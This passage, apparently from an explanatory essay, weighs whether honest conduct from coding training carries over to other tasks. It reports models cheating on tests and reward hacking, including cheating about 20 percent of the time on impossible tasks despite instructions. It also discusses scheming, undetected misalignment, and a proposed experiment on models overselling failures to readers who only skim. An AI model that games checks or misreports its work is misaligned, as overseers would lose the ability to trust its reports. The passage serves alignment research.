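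Together, these experiments suggest that cheating usually spreads to similar tasks and only sometimes to a model's wider character. They provide much less evidence about whether honesty spreads. The nearest evidence comes from the comparison models that Golechha and colleagues trained on the same coding tasks with the tricks disabled, which makes them resemble well-supervised coding agents. One of these models drifted slightly toward misbehavior on the unrelated tests, so there is no sign that honest practice on code improved its conduct elsewhere. But a small benefit would be hard to see, because models that start with very low rates of misbehavior have little room to improve.

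### Newer models and better scores

The companies' own measures suggest steady improvement. Leike reports audit results that point this way, and Greenblatt quotes Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory blog, 2026) that models across the industry have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable. He is especially encouraged that this has continued past the point where people can reliably supervise models, and that models show little sign of scheming, which lets developers use one model to monitor another. If he is right, good conduct does not depend on people being able to check the work themselves.

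Barak thinks that alignment is improving too slowly to keep up with the growing stakes, and that dishonesty and reward hacking are still unsolved. He also rejects the view that current models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research.

Barak's critics objected that he treats detected misalignment as if it were all the misalignment there is. Developers keep changing a model until its measured faults disappear, so its scores would improve even if its hidden faults remained. One critic compared this to weighing a speck of iron on a scale too coarse to register it. Others added that the absence of scheming so far is not a trend, because researchers who worry about scheming mostly expected it in more capable models. Barak answered that people also notice the improvement in everyday use, and that undetected misalignment may exist but still be limited.

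Greenblatt objects that a fixed set of tests gets easier for newer models, so it can't measure their conduct on the hardest work, where misbehavior is most common. When researchers gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clear instructions not to cheat, it cheated about 20 percent of the time, a rate Greenblatt says is similar to that of earlier models.

In April he gave a 70 percent chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar difficulty to his own, and a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. But he thought the faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can check the answer. If that forecast is right, rising scores on code will be weak evidence of how models behave on the tasks where people most need to trust them.

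### What a decisive experiment would compare

Researchers could distinguish between the possibilities using three copies of the same model. They would train one on coding tasks with sound, well-protected tests, train another on the same tasks with tests it can pass by cheating, and give the third no further training. All three would then do work outside programming, such as assessing old policy proposals whose results the researchers know and the model doesn't. Half the time, the researchers would tell the model that an expert will check every claim, and half the time that a busy official will skim its report.

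The number to compare is the share of each copy's failures that it reports as successes. That way, a copy doesn't look more honest just because it fails less often.

If honest work carries over, the copy trained with sound tests should hide fewer failures than the untrained copy, even when it expects the reader only to skim. If nothing carries over, the three copies should behave alike. If models learn to satisfy the checker, the copy trained with sound tests should report accurately to the expert and oversell its work to the busy official.

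Such an experiment would need about 330 failures in each group to have the conventional 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 35 to 25 percent in the share of failures that are hidden. Three copies under two conditions make six groups, or about 2,000 failures. If the copies fail half their tasks, the experiment would take about 4,000 attempts, and somebody has to know the right answer to each task. METR's 2025 comparison of test results with detailed human review covered only 18 tasks. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several families of models, since EleutherAI found that families differ.

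The result would apply only to work that somebody can grade, even if months later. But experts may disagree for years about whether a plan for aligning a more capable AI is sound. Nobody could count the model's hidden failures on a question like that, and trusting its answer would mean assuming that it behaved as it did on gradable work.
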